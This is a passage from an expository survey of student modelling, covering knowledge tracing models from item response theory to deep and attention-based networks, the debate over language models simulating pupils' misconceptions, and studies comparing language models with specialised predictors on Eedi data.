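When a is 2, the students one unit above and below the difficulty have chances of 0.88 and 0.12 of answering correctly. When a is 0.5, their chances are 0.62 and 0.38, so the answer is much weaker evidence of who is stronger.

Item response theory was designed for tests, and the basic version assumes that ability stays fixed. That is a poor assumption for a tutor that is trying to teach. Learning factors analysis, which Hao Cen, Kenneth Koedinger and Brian Junker published in 2006, adds a count of practice:

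P(right) = σ(θ + β + γN)

Here β is how easy the skill is, N is how often the student has practised it, and γ is how much each attempt helps. If a question needs several skills, the formula adds up β + γN for each of them.

Performance factors analysis (2009) counts successes and failures separately and drops the ability term:

P(right) = σ(β + γc + ρf)

The formula multiplies the number of earlier right answers a student has given on the skill, c, by γ and the number of wrong ones, f, by ρ, then adds a baseline, β. If β is −0.5, γ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.1, a student with three right answers and one wrong has a chance of σ(0.5), or 0.62, of getting the next problem right. A student with one right and three wrong has a chance of σ(0.1), or 0.52. Learning factors analysis gives both students the same forecast if they have equal ability, because both have practised four times. Neither formula uses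 the order of the answers.

These formulas are all forms of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features and passes the total through σ, so researchers can combine their features in one model. The best logistic model in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* (Gervet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) combined the student's ability, the question's difficulty, and counts of right and wrong answers, both on the skill and overall. It used the logarithm of each count, so that the fiftieth right answer adds less than the second.

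### Deep knowledge tracing

In all of these models, researchers decide in advance which features of a student's history matter. Piech and colleagues instead use a recurrent neural network to learn those features. The network processes a sequence one item at a time and updates a summary of what came before.

The input represents the student's latest answer as a list of numbers. If there are M exercises, the list has 2M positions, one for a correct answer to each exercise and one for a wrong answer. The position that matches the student's answer holds 1, and the rest hold 0. For large sets of exercises, a shorter random code replaces this list.

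The summary is the hidden state, a list of 200 numbers in their experiments. After each answer, the network computes a new state from the latest input and the previous state:

hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

The W's are tables of weights that training adjusts, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. The output is a list with one probability for every exercise:

yₜ = σ(W₃hₜ + b₂)

The program predicts the next answer by looking up the next exercise. An LSTM, a more elaborate version of the network, has gates that control when it keeps or clears each number in the state, so it can retain information for longer.

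The deep model has only one hidden state, so a student's answer about finding where a line crosses the axis can change the forecast for graphing the line. Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a separate model for each skill and would miss the connection. But the deep model is much larger, with roughly 250,000 adjustable parameters for 50 skills compared with 200 in the Bayesian model (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016, *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*).

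The deep model is closer to the older methods than it looks. Its output for an exercise is σ of a weighted sum of the hidden state plus a constant. This is item response theory with 200 abilities instead of one, all of which can change after every answer. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) uses this connection to simplify the output step, and its simpler versions predicted better on several data sets.

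However, the 200 numbers have no labels, so nobody can tell from them whether the pupil can borrow. Researchers who want an estimate for a skill have to construct one. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019), for example, averages the forecasts for all the exercises that use the skill.

Later models replace the running summary with attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. In self-attentive knowledge tracing (Pandey and Karypis, 2019), the program scores how similar the next question is to each earlier question and answer in the student's history. It uses these scores to take a weighted average of the earlier items, then converts that average into the probability of a correct answer. For a question on borrowing, it might give most of the weight to two subtraction problems from last week and almost none to yesterday's geometry. A related model, AKT, also makes the weights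 decay with time, so older answers count for less.

### How much did deep models gain?

Piech and colleagues reported a large improvement over Bayesian knowledge tracing. On a benchmark from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, their model reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 0.69 for the best previously published result. On Khan Academy data, their model scored 0.85 and Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.68.

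Two groups re-examined the ASSISTments result the following year. Khajah and colleagues found that Piech's group appeared to have scored the two methods differently. For the deep model, Piech's group pooled all predictions and computed a single AUC. For the Bayesian model, they seem to have computed one AUC per skill and averaged them, which gives no credit for predicting that some skills are easier than others. When Khajah and colleagues scored the Bayesian model the same way as the deep one, its AUC was 0.73. They then added forgetting to the model, so that recent answers counted for more, and its AUC rose to 0.83. On average across four data sets, a Bayesian model with forgetting, individual student abilities and automatic grouping of exercises into skills did as well as the deep one.

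Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016), in *Back to the basics*, found duplicate answers in the data. When a problem involved several skills, the file had one row for each, so the same answer appeared several times in succession. These duplicates made up about a quarter of the rows. The deep model processed the rows in order, so its input often already included the answer it was supposed to predict. The usual Bayesian method processes each skill separately, so it did not have this advantage. Wilson and colleagues could reproduce the 0.86 only with the duplicates left in. Without them, item response theory matched or outperformed the deep model on all three of their data sets.

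Gervet and colleagues then compared the methods on nine data sets. These are the AUCs of their best logistic model and of deep knowledge tracing:

| Data set | Logistic regression | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| Algebra I 2005–06 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006–07 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Spanish exercises | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
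| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.702 | 0.731 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Engineering statics | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel AI mathematics | 0.765 | 0.772 |

The deep model scored 0.757, below logistic regression, on the benchmark where it had once scored 0.86. It led on five of the nine datasets, by 0.007 to 0.056, but the largest gap shrank to 0.016 when the researchers counted only first attempts at each question. The deep model did best with a lot of data. When the researchers trained both models on different amounts of the Squirrel AI data, it overtook logistic regression at about a million answers. The attention model never beat it.

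Deep models therefore have an advantage in some conditions, but it is only a few hundredths of AUC, far less than the 0.17 gain over the best earlier result that Piech and colleagues reported. Supporters can still argue for using deep models. Gervet and colleagues see no reason to use one model for every purpose, so a tutor could choose problems with whichever model forecasts best, even an opaque one, while researchers study learning with one that is easier to interpret. Tutoring systems still use the older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in production, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026).

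But a model with a good AUC isn't necessarily safe to act on. Gervet and colleagues found that the best models' probabilities were badly off on some data sets, which is a problem for a tutor that moves pupils on once the model's estimate reaches 0.95. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, cite a study in which deep models did much worse on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so part of their success came from the uneven mix of answers in the benchmarks. They also note that a deep model sometimes lowers its estimate of a skill after a correct answer.

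Predicting a student's next answer may also be the wrong goal. *Predicting Students' Future Success* cites findings that the models best at predicting the next answer are not necessarily best at predicting how students will do on a test after they finish using the software. Success within a tutor depends partly on temporary factors, such as how engaged the student is that day.

### What right and wrong leave out

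The main limit of all these methods is that they record a mistake only as "wrong". A pupil who believes that 0 − N = N gets 50 − 23 wrong, 52 − 27 right, 60 − 34 wrong and 61 − 35 right. These answers are perfectly predictable from the belief. But if all four problems are labelled "borrowing", the Bayesian model with the earlier values raises the chance of a right answer to 0.57 before 60 − 34, which the pupil gets wrong, and lowers it to 0.35 before 61 − 35, which the pupil gets right.

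Defenders of the statistical approach can answer that the skill labels are at fault. If "borrowing with a zero on top" is labelled separately from other borrowing, the model soon learns that the pupil always fails at the first and succeeds at the second. A deep model trained on individual questions might find the pattern without any labels. This is a good answer for forecasting, but pupils with other bugs also fail every problem with a zero on top, and the model receives the same "wrong" for all of them.

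Better statistics can't recover the difference from the standard public data sets, which leave out what students wrote. Worden and colleagues note that this omission did little harm while every model worked from identifiers, and that licensing restrictions were often a reason for it. Some data sets include students' answers, and researchers have extended knowledge tracing to use them.

### Option tracing

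Ghosh, Raspat and Lan (2021), in *Option Tracing*, predict which option a student will choose on a multiple-choice question. They adapt existing deep models by adding the student's chosen option to each input and outputting a probability for each of the four options instead of a single probability. Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the option the student picked.

They tested this on Eedi, a data set with more than 15 million answers to mathematics questions, and on EdNet, which has over 95 million answers. On Eedi the models predicted the chosen option correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 57% for always picking each question's most popular option. On EdNet the figures were about 68% and 66%. Most of the popular options are right answers, so these scores depend both on predicting who will be right and on predicting which mistake the others will make. On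 a measure that gives rarely chosen options equal weight, the models scored about 0.31 on Eedi, not far above the 0.25 for random guessing.

They also checked whether the model had learned anything about misconceptions. If two wrong options on different questions come from the same error, students who choose one should tend to choose the other, and the model should represent them similarly. An expert sorted the wrong options on order-of-operations questions into 14 types of error, and the researchers compared these with the model's own groups. The agreement was 0.37, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model put five of the eight options involving a mistake with negative signs into one group.

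The method failed on two options that both fitted a student who works from left to right, and so answers 2 + 3 × 4 with 20. Of the students who chose one of these options, only 51% chose the other, and 34% answered the other question correctly. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that students may not make an error consistently, which agrees with VanLehn's unstable bugs. This also means the method has difficulty for the same reason as explicit rules. If half the students drop the error by the next question, a program can't group the options by which students choose both.

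### Open-ended knowledge tracing

Multiple-choice options cover only the mistakes that the question writer thought of. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-based Open-Ended Knowledge Tracing for Computer Science Education*, instead try to predict the entire program that a student will write. Their data come from 46,825 submissions by 246 college students to 50 programming questions over a semester.

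Liu and colleagues combine a deep knowledge tracing model with a small language model, GPT-2. The tracing model reads the text of each question and the code the student submitted, and updates a hidden state. GPT-2 represents each word of the next question as a list of numbers, and the system combines each list with the student's hidden state. GPT-2 in effect receives a slightly different question for each student, and then writes the code it predicts that student will submit. Training the two models together pushes the hidden state to contain whatever helps predict the student's code.

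They scored the result with CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two programs are in wording and structure and has a maximum of 1. On first submissions, the system scored 0.69, while a version with no tracing model, which saw only the student's previous question and code, scored 0.52. When they included later attempts at the same question, the scores were 0.73 and 0.47. So the student's longer history carries information about what the student will write, and the language model can use it.

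However, similarity is a weak test of whether the system predicts the student's *mistake*. Two almost identical programs may differ only in that one has "less than" where the other has "less than or equal to", and that one symbol may be the whole error. The data included no test cases, so Liu and colleagues could not check whether the predicted code failed in the same way as the student's.

*Test Case-Informed Knowledge Tracing for Open-ended Coding Tasks* (2024) fills this gap for some of the questions. It adds test cases to the data and trains a language model to predict both the student's code and whether that code passes each test. Knowing which tests a program passes and fails is more informative than a single "wrong", since a program that fails only when its input is empty has a different fault from one that fails every time.

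## Language models as students: the case for and the case against

In open-ended knowledge tracing, the language model only predicts the code a student would write, and a separate model tracks what the student knows. Some researchers want the language model to do both. Given a student's past answers, or a description of the student, it would answer new questions, make mistakes and respond to a teacher as that student would. Critics think this produces text that sounds like a student, with no consistent way of reasoning behind it.

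### The case for

A language model might be able to model pupils even though it learns from text and never meets one. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that text carries information about the people who wrote it, and that predicting the text well requires using that information. He imagines an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author, and no label shows which kind of author wrote it.

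A language model trained on an encyclopedia whose authors hold conflicting beliefs can't have one coherent set of beliefs. But to predict how an article continues, it has to infer which kind of author wrote the beginning. Andreas built a small version of this setup by training a network on 10,000 articles. Halfway through an article, he could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for one kind of author, 89% of the text the network generated fitted that author's beliefs.

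Pupils are among the authors of text on the web. They post wrong workings when they ask for help, and teachers discuss the mistakes they see. If a page begins with 182 − 125 = 63 and 94 − 38 = 64, the most likely answer to 71 − 46 further down is 35, not 25. A model that predicts text well should repeat the mistake on that page and subtract correctly on a page where the pupil does. On this view, the model has no belief of its own about subtraction to set aside. Andreas claims only that current models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs.

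Language models can also read the question. Software that identifies a question only by its number can't forecast much about it until students have answered it. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) give the example of a question that asks how many floors Asha must go down from her office on level 7 to her car on level −2. A pupil who ignores the minus sign will answer 5 instead of 9, and anyone who reads the question can see that risk before any pupil has tried it. A skill label also leaves out the wording, which affects how well students do on word problems. Norris and colleagues treat knowledge tracing as text prediction, fine-tuning a model to fill in "Correct" or "Incorrect" after a written history of the student's answers. Since that history is text, it could also include what the student wrote.

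Supporters also expect training to help. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, note that most research on reasoning in language models tries to make the reasoning correct. They find that models are much worse at reproducing a given misconception than at solving the problem. Their method, MISTAKE, tries to close this gap by training a model on faulty reasoning it generated itself.

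Sonkar and colleagues also rely on fine-tuning. They require a student model to solve other problems correctly, which suggests why a capable model is a good starting point. A pupil who never borrows still knows the subtraction facts, lines up the columns and understands a word problem about apples. Anyone modeling this pupil with hand-written rules has to write rules for all of those skills, whereas a language model already has them.

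### The case against

The training that makes a language model correct and helpful also makes it less like the pupil it is supposed to imitate. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox. A model playing a child who can't borrow in subtraction has learned the correct procedure that the child lacks, and it can't "unknow" it. They worry that its mistakes will be an expert's solution with a superficial change. For example, it might answer 58 to 182 − 125, where the correct answer is 57. That could pass for a child's mistake but doesn't come from the pupil's faulty method.

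Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for a simulated pupil that shows more skill than its profile allows. Their third-grader, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. When a teacher asks how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, he should write the sum down and answer 315. The simulation gave the correct answer, 295. In another conversation, the teacher offered a hint, and the simulation replied that it had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. A child who understood the mistake that well would hardly need the hint. The simulation can also show too little skill. When asked to take 70 from 120, it answered "I don't know", although Raphael's method gives 150.

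Staying in the role of a student is harder in conversation, because a model trained to be helpful tends to respond to a teacher's objection with the right answer. Do and colleagues found that simulated students corrected themselves at similarly high rates whether or not the teacher's comment was relevant to their mistake.

Such failures do the most damage when simulated pupils stand in for real ones. A trainee teacher whose simulated pupil masters borrowing after one hint may conclude that one hint is enough. Yuan and colleagues call such a simulator a "pedagogical placebo". *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutoring program trained on one simulator can learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator, and that an unrealistic simulator will also distort the program's test score. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, complain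 that many developers train and test tutors on simulated students, often created with just a simple prompt, and that few have measured how good these simulations are. According to *StudentSim* (2026), teachers in earlier research found simulated students too attentive, too articulate, emotionally flat and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

### Does knowing the right answer get in the way?

People who write distractors invent realistic wrong answers to questions they can solve, and language models seem able to do the same. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reasoning two models wrote out while inventing distractors for school mathematics questions. For (6 + 9m)/3, a model first found the correct answer, 2 + 3m. It then supposed that a student might divide only the 6, which gives 2 + 9m, divide only the 9m, which gives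 6 + 3m, or add 6 and 9m to get 15m, which gives 5m. Both models worked out a full correct solution first in more than 90% of cases. Telling a model the right answer in advance brought its distractors closer to the ones experts had written.

Knowing the right answer can help a model produce a good wrong one. But a question writer needs to produce the wrong answer only once, while a model simulating a pupil has to keep making the same mistake through a whole conversation, with the correct solution available to it at every turn.

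Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less. Having a model reason harder before replying didn't reliably reduce leaks, and it made them slightly more common in conversations. The comparison is rough, because they replayed only moments at which one of the models had already leaked. Still, it suggests that the difficulty lies in controlling which knowledge reaches the answer, rather than in the knowledge itself. To control this, a developer needs a definite account of what the pupil can and can't do, and a way to make the model stick to it.

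### What a valid simulation has to specify

Yuan and colleagues try to set out what such an account should contain. They define student simulation as generating text within an epistemic boundary, which consists of whatever the simulated learner can draw on at a given moment, together with the misconceptions and gaps that shape the learner's errors. They set three requirements for a simulation:

- It applies the misconception consistently on the types of problem where it is relevant.
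- Its mistakes and explanations follow from the stated boundary, and they stay stable across equivalent problems and through a conversation.
- Elsewhere it performs at the learner's assumed level, without expert shortcuts and without random errors.

They also want every developer to publish an Epistemic State Specification, which describes the learner's knowledge, strategies and resources, what produces the systematic errors, and how the learner's state changes, if at all. For the pupil who wrote 63, the specification might list subtraction facts up to 20, place value and carrying in addition. The source of error would be the rule "take the smaller digit from the larger". The specification might also include the condition that the pupil gives up this rule only after learning why the ones column needs a ten.

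The specification comes with a label from E0 to E4. The last column of this table applies the levels to a pupil who can't borrow.

| Level | What the developer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No definite state | "Act like a child who is bad at subtraction" |
| E1 | Fixed limits on what the learner knows | "Can't subtract with borrowing", for the whole session |
| E2 | A state that changes with an outside signal, such as progress through the curriculum | A borrowing score that rises after each lesson |
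| E3 | Misconceptions or partial procedures that cause the errors | The smaller-from-larger rule |
| E4 | A state, and changes in it, fitted to data from real learners | The rule, with its rate of disappearance estimated from children's work |

A developer who claims E3 has to list the misconceptions, identify the mechanism that produces the errors, and show that the same misconception produces similar errors on equivalent problems. A developer who claims E4 also has to compare simulated learning with human learning. These requirements let other researchers check the label.

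Yuan and colleagues allow a system to claim a level only if it meets the criteria for every level below. But a system can meet the criteria for E3 without meeting those for E2, which requires a state that changes. BUGGY's simulated pupils have explicit bugs that cause all their errors, which satisfies E3, but the bugs never change. Yuan and colleagues also place Generative Students, a system that simulates answers to multiple-choice questions, at E3 without describing any way for its profiles to change. The causes of a learner's errors and the way the learner changes are better treated as separate questions.

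The paper is theoretical, and according to its limitations section, developers may be unable to enforce the boundaries they specify. A developer can write Raphael's rule into a prompt, and the model may still answer correctly. Someone still has to test whether the model does what the developer intended.

### Four tests of a simulated pupil

In this debate, pattern matching means producing answers that resemble the wrong answers in a model's training text or prompt. Modelling the reasoning means producing them through a process that functions like the pupil's own procedure. Both can produce the wrong answer 63 for 182 − 125, but they should lead to different behaviour in other situations.

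A language model that captures a pupil's reasoning makes the same error on new problems where the misconception applies. If the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, the model answers 354 for 413 − 167 instead of 246. A model that only matches patterns may reproduce the error on a familiar example, then solve this problem correctly or make an unrelated mistake. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because a pupil who never learned to borrow may switch between workarounds and write 354 one day and 300 the next. But an answer of 356 would count against the model, because it comes from borrowing without reducing the next column, and this pupil doesn't borrow.

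The model should answer correctly where the misconception doesn't apply. It should get 53 for 96 − 43, but a pattern matcher may get this wrong simply because the prompt describes a pupil who struggles with subtraction. Less obviously, the model should answer 9 to 18 − 9, because Raphael's profile says he has memorised the subtraction facts up to 20. His faulty rule, applied column by column, would give 11. A pupil can have more than one method, so a program that ran the rule on every subtraction would fail this test.

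The simulated pupil should also change its mind only for reasons that are relevant given what else the pupil knows. If a teacher points out that 63 + 125 makes 188, not 182, a pupil who knows that addition undoes subtraction has a good reason to reconsider. The same point shouldn't persuade Raphael, who doesn't know how to check an answer this way. A program that solves the problem afresh whenever a teacher objects will answer 57 in both cases. The wording of the reply is also evidence. Do and colleagues contrast a simulated student that says "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57" with one that asks why it can't subtract the smaller digit from the larger.

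Finally, the simulation should improve with practice as learners do. Yuan and colleagues warn that prompted simulations often jump from novice to expert. If each problem gives a pupil who can't borrow a 0.1 chance of learning how, as in the earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing, 41% of such pupils would have learned after five problems and 65% after ten. A simulated class fails this test if it masters borrowing after a single explanation or never improves. Its mistakes along the way should also be those of a learner. A pupil who has just learned to borrow may solve 52 − 27 but get stuck on 502 − 137, where the digit to borrow from is a zero.

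This is harder to test for a single child, who will already have heard one explanation before hearing another. *StudentSim* suggests controlled studies in which real students get the same guidance as the simulated ones. All four tests need to be judged against real pupils, since some children do change a right answer or drop a misconception for no good reason. Giving a simulator a longer profile or more of a student's history doesn't show that it is accurate. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* argues that only comparison with real learners reveals the remaining mismatch.

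### Could pattern matching pass all four?

Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary computer that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass all four tests without any reasoning. But the table would need entries for about 400,000 problems that subtract one three-digit number from a larger one, as well as for every word problem and every comment a teacher might make. No training text covers all of these. A language model that passed on thousands of newly written problems would need a shorter way of reaching the answers, and that method would serve the same function as the pupil's rule.

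A language model could simulate a pupil without following the pupil's steps. It might work out the correct answer, 57, and then alter it, as the models did when they invented distractors. If its answers matched the pupil's on every new problem, after every comment and over weeks of practice, the different steps wouldn't matter to a tutor that relied on those answers. The tutor could try three explanations on the simulated pupil and give the real one whichever worked. An explicit rule alone would be less useful for this, because BUGGY's simulated pupils can't respond to an explanation.

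The tutor would still have to find out whether the child has this misconception. Yuan and colleagues separate simulating a student from inferring a learner's state, and a program could do the first well but not the second. A teacher might also want to check the diagnosis. That is easy if the program contains a written rule, but a teacher can't read a language model's weights.

A perfect imitation would also fail to explain why children make this mistake and not others. Psychologists have been arguing about the same problem with Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. It predicted people's behaviour better than specialised models. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition, partly because it doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour. No serious theory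 of memory allows memories to become more available as time passes, but Centaur could have learned that pattern too if it had been in the data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that several general-purpose language models also beat a psychological model on one of the tasks, and suggests that the scoring may reward statistical prediction more than a faithful account of how people think.

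The equivalent in subtraction is the star-bug, which counts against repair theory whenever the theory generates one. A language model could presumably learn to imitate a pupil with a star-bug as easily as the one who wrote 63. A tutor can do without an explanation when it deals with mistakes that teachers have already recorded. For a new topic, or lessons in a new order, the designer would need one to predict which mistakes pupils will make.

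## Can language models predict whether a student will answer correctly?

Predicting whether a student will answer correctly is the least demanding test of a student model. Specialised knowledge tracing models may have been trained on hundreds of earlier answers to the next question, though they usually can't read the question itself. A language model can read it, but has no record of how earlier students did on it unless researchers fine-tune the model.

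Published comparisons conflict on whether language models or specialised models make better predictions. In some, prompted language models do no better than a program that always predicts "correct", but in one, a fine-tuned language model beats every specialised model by a wide margin.

### Early attempts without question text

*Towards Modeling Learner Performance with Large Language Models* (Neshaei, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison on three standard data sets. The prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the number of questions the student had answered correctly so far, the number answered wrongly, and the ID number of the next question. The model had to reply "CORRECT" or "WRONG". Its AUC was no better than that of naive rules, one of which predicts from the student's average so far.

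The researchers then fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on similar prompts, which raised the AUC by 0.18 to 0.21. The fine-tuned model matched or beat Bayesian knowledge tracing on all three data sets. Logistic regression and the deep models still had higher AUCs, by as little as 0.02 on the largest data set and as much as 0.13 on the smallest.

These prompts contained no information about the content of the questions, so the model couldn't use anything it had learned about mathematics or pupils. Most later studies include the text of the questions.

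### The Eedi comparison

Bhattacharyya and colleagues presented their comparison at the Educational Data Mining conference in June 2026. Three of the four authors work for Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The study used 50 answers from each of 1,600 students. The models started with a student's first ten answers and predicted the other 40, using all earlier answers each time, for a total of 64,000 predictions. The specialised models were trained on 512,000 answers from 12,800 other students, and this training data included the test questions.

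The prompt listed the text, answer options and topic of each earlier question, and whether the student had answered it correctly. It then gave the next question and asked for a single word, "Yes" or "No". The table also shows the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The score for wrong answers combines the share of predicted wrong answers that were actually wrong with the share of actual wrong answers that the program predicted. Yearly costs are for 100,000 students.

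| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per student | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi's own tracing model, with question text | 72.8% | 0.674 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| Self-attentive knowledge tracing | 72.7% | 0.669 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.650 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.592 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 66.5% | 0.527 | 128 | $1,230 |
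| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 64.6% | 0.533 | 3,299 | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 58.6% | 0.579 | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 33.5% | 0.251 | 1,599 | $11,991 |

None of the prompted models beat the majority baseline of 66.5%. The fine-tuned Llama did, and came within two points of the specialised models.

The language models cost more to run than specialised models, but part of the gap comes from the hardware. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen one student at a time on a rented computer with no graphics chip, which is very slow. GPT-4o mini, run through OpenAI's own service, cost about two cents per student per year. A specialised model is still more than a thousand times cheaper, but two cents wouldn't deter a school if the predictions were better.

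The last row of the table doesn't measure prediction, because the untrained Llama often failed to reply in the required format. Its accuracy and F1 are exactly those of a program that always predicts that the student will answer incorrectly, since 33.5% of the answers were wrong. The other prompted models were small or cheap ones released in 2024 and 2025, and the prompt forbade written reasoning, so the comparison covers what a platform could deploy cheaply, not what the best language models can do.

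Unlike the prompted models, the specialised models were also trained on about 120 answers to each question on average, enough to show which questions students find hard. The paper describes its 66.5% baseline as predicting from each question's average, but that figure is the overall share of right answers. A baseline that used each question's success rate would predict failure on the hardest questions and should score higher. Some of the specialised models' six-point lead may therefore come from information about question difficulty rather than about individual students.

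### Good ranking, bad cut-off

GPT-4o mini had the lowest accuracy of the three prompted models that followed the format, but the best F1. It probably predicted too many failures, which lowered its accuracy but identified more of the students who did fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the prompted models didn't infer that students usually answer correctly. AUC would show whether such a model at least ranks students correctly, but the paper doesn't report it.

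*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on a smaller set of Eedi data with 623 students. Prompted with each student's history, the model predicted answers with 67% accuracy. Always predicting a right answer would have scored 68%, the share of all answers that were right. However, the model's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the best of 13 trained specialised models.

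On XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics data set where 85% of answers were right, the same model had an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 33%. It usually scored right answers higher than wrong ones, but its cutoff led it to predict that nearly all answers would be wrong. A few hundred real answers would be enough to correct the cutoff. Accuracy therefore understates how much prompted models can infer from a student's history.

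The specialised models in this test had only a few hundred students to learn from, and Gervet and colleagues found that deep models need far more. Even so, two of them beat Gemma on the Chinese data, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81. Still, the test results suggest that a new platform with few recorded answers might get better rankings from a prompted language model than from a model it trained itself.

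### Next Token Knowledge Tracing

The text-prediction method of Norris and colleagues came after another system, *CLST*, which had also fine-tuned a language model as a knowledge tracer, to cope with new students and questions. The newer method works like this:

1. The program writes the student's history as one long text. Each entry contains a question, its answer options, its identifying number and its concept, followed by "Correct" or "Incorrect".
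2. It adds the next question in the same form, without the outcome.
3. The language model computes the probability that the next word is "Correct", and this is the forecast.
4. During training, the program compares the forecast with what the student did and adjusts the model to make the real outcome more likely.

Norris and colleagues count the training error only on the outcome words, and the other words serve as context. Language models normally train on every word in a text, but here that would train the model mostly to predict the wording of mathematics questions. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the real outcome. If the model gives "Correct" a probability of 0.8, the error is 0.22 when the student is right and 1.61 when the student is wrong.

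They used Llama models with one and three billion parameters. To save computing power, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. The data came from a public Eedi release of 1.9 million answers by 39,873 students to 1,657 questions, and 62.3% of the answers were right. They trained on 90% of the students and tested on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
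| Deep knowledge tracing | 63.2% | 0.732 |
| AKT (attention model) | 68.3% | 0.724 |
| AKT with question text | 68.9% | 0.722 |
| DTransformer (attention model) | 68.9% | 0.732 |
| Llama 3B, prompted only | 66.8% | 0.756 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned, question numbers only | 69.2% | 0.771 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned, numbers and concept names | 76.8% | 0.846 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned, full text | 77.2% | 0.891 |
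| Llama 3B, fine-tuned, full text | 78.9% | 0.903 |

With only question numbers, the fine-tuned Llama 3B was slightly better than the specialised models. Adding concept names raised its AUC by 0.075, and adding the full text raised it by another 0.057.

Norris and colleagues also kept ten questions out of training, chosen to cover a range of topics and difficulty, and tested the models on 7,297 students' answers to them. The language model's F1 was 0.843 on both the questions used in training and the new ones, while the baseline models' F1 fell from 0.777 to 0.732 on the new questions.

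The drop in the baselines' F1 scores is weaker evidence than it looks. F1 here seems to be calculated only for correct answers, so a program that always predicts "correct" would show the same drop if 64% of answers to the old questions and 58% of answers to the new ones were right. The language model's steady score is more informative, although ten questions is a small sample.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

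Both teams fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on Eedi data that included the question text and tested it on new students answering questions seen in training. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' model was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "correct", and Norris and colleagues' was about 14 points more accurate. Since both studies included the question text and split the data this way, neither choice explains the difference.

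The specialised models in Norris and colleagues' results were weak, which explains part of the gap between them and the language models. Their deep knowledge tracing model scored 63.2% for accuracy and 77.5% for F1 in all five training runs. A program that always predicted "correct" would get the same scores if 63.2% of the answers were right. In the other study, the same type of model beat such a program by five points. The untrained Llama also had a higher AUC than every trained specialised model, which is odd because those models had about a thousand answers to each question to learn from.

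But the other specialised models did about equally well in both studies, five or six points above always predicting "correct". So the studies disagree mostly about how good the fine-tuned language model is. Norris and colleagues had over three times as much training data. They also allowed very long histories, while the other study stopped at 50 answers, and they counted errors only on the outcome words. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say little about how they trained their Llama. Any of these differences might matter, but together they seem unlikely to explain a gap of almost ten points.

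The size of the gain from question text is also surprising. If a thousand students have answered a question, their answers are a more reliable guide to its difficulty than its wording. The text can still show how the question relates to others that the student got wrong, but specialised models have had mixed results from using it. Norris and colleagues found that adding text to AKT did not improve its AUC, and Eedi's own model, which uses question text, beat the self-attentive model by 0.1 points.

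Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, found that adding representations of the question text to deep knowledge tracing didn't reliably improve its predictions. Using the text to sort questions into new skill groups helped on two ASSISTments data sets and hurt on a third. By contrast, *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2024) reports that adding question content improved specialised models on two data sets, one of them from Eedi, and usually helped most when there were few students to train on.

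No independent group appears to have repeated Norris and colleagues' experiment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the paper but didn't run its method. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that they tested on a single data set, and they planned to publish their code only after the paper was accepted.

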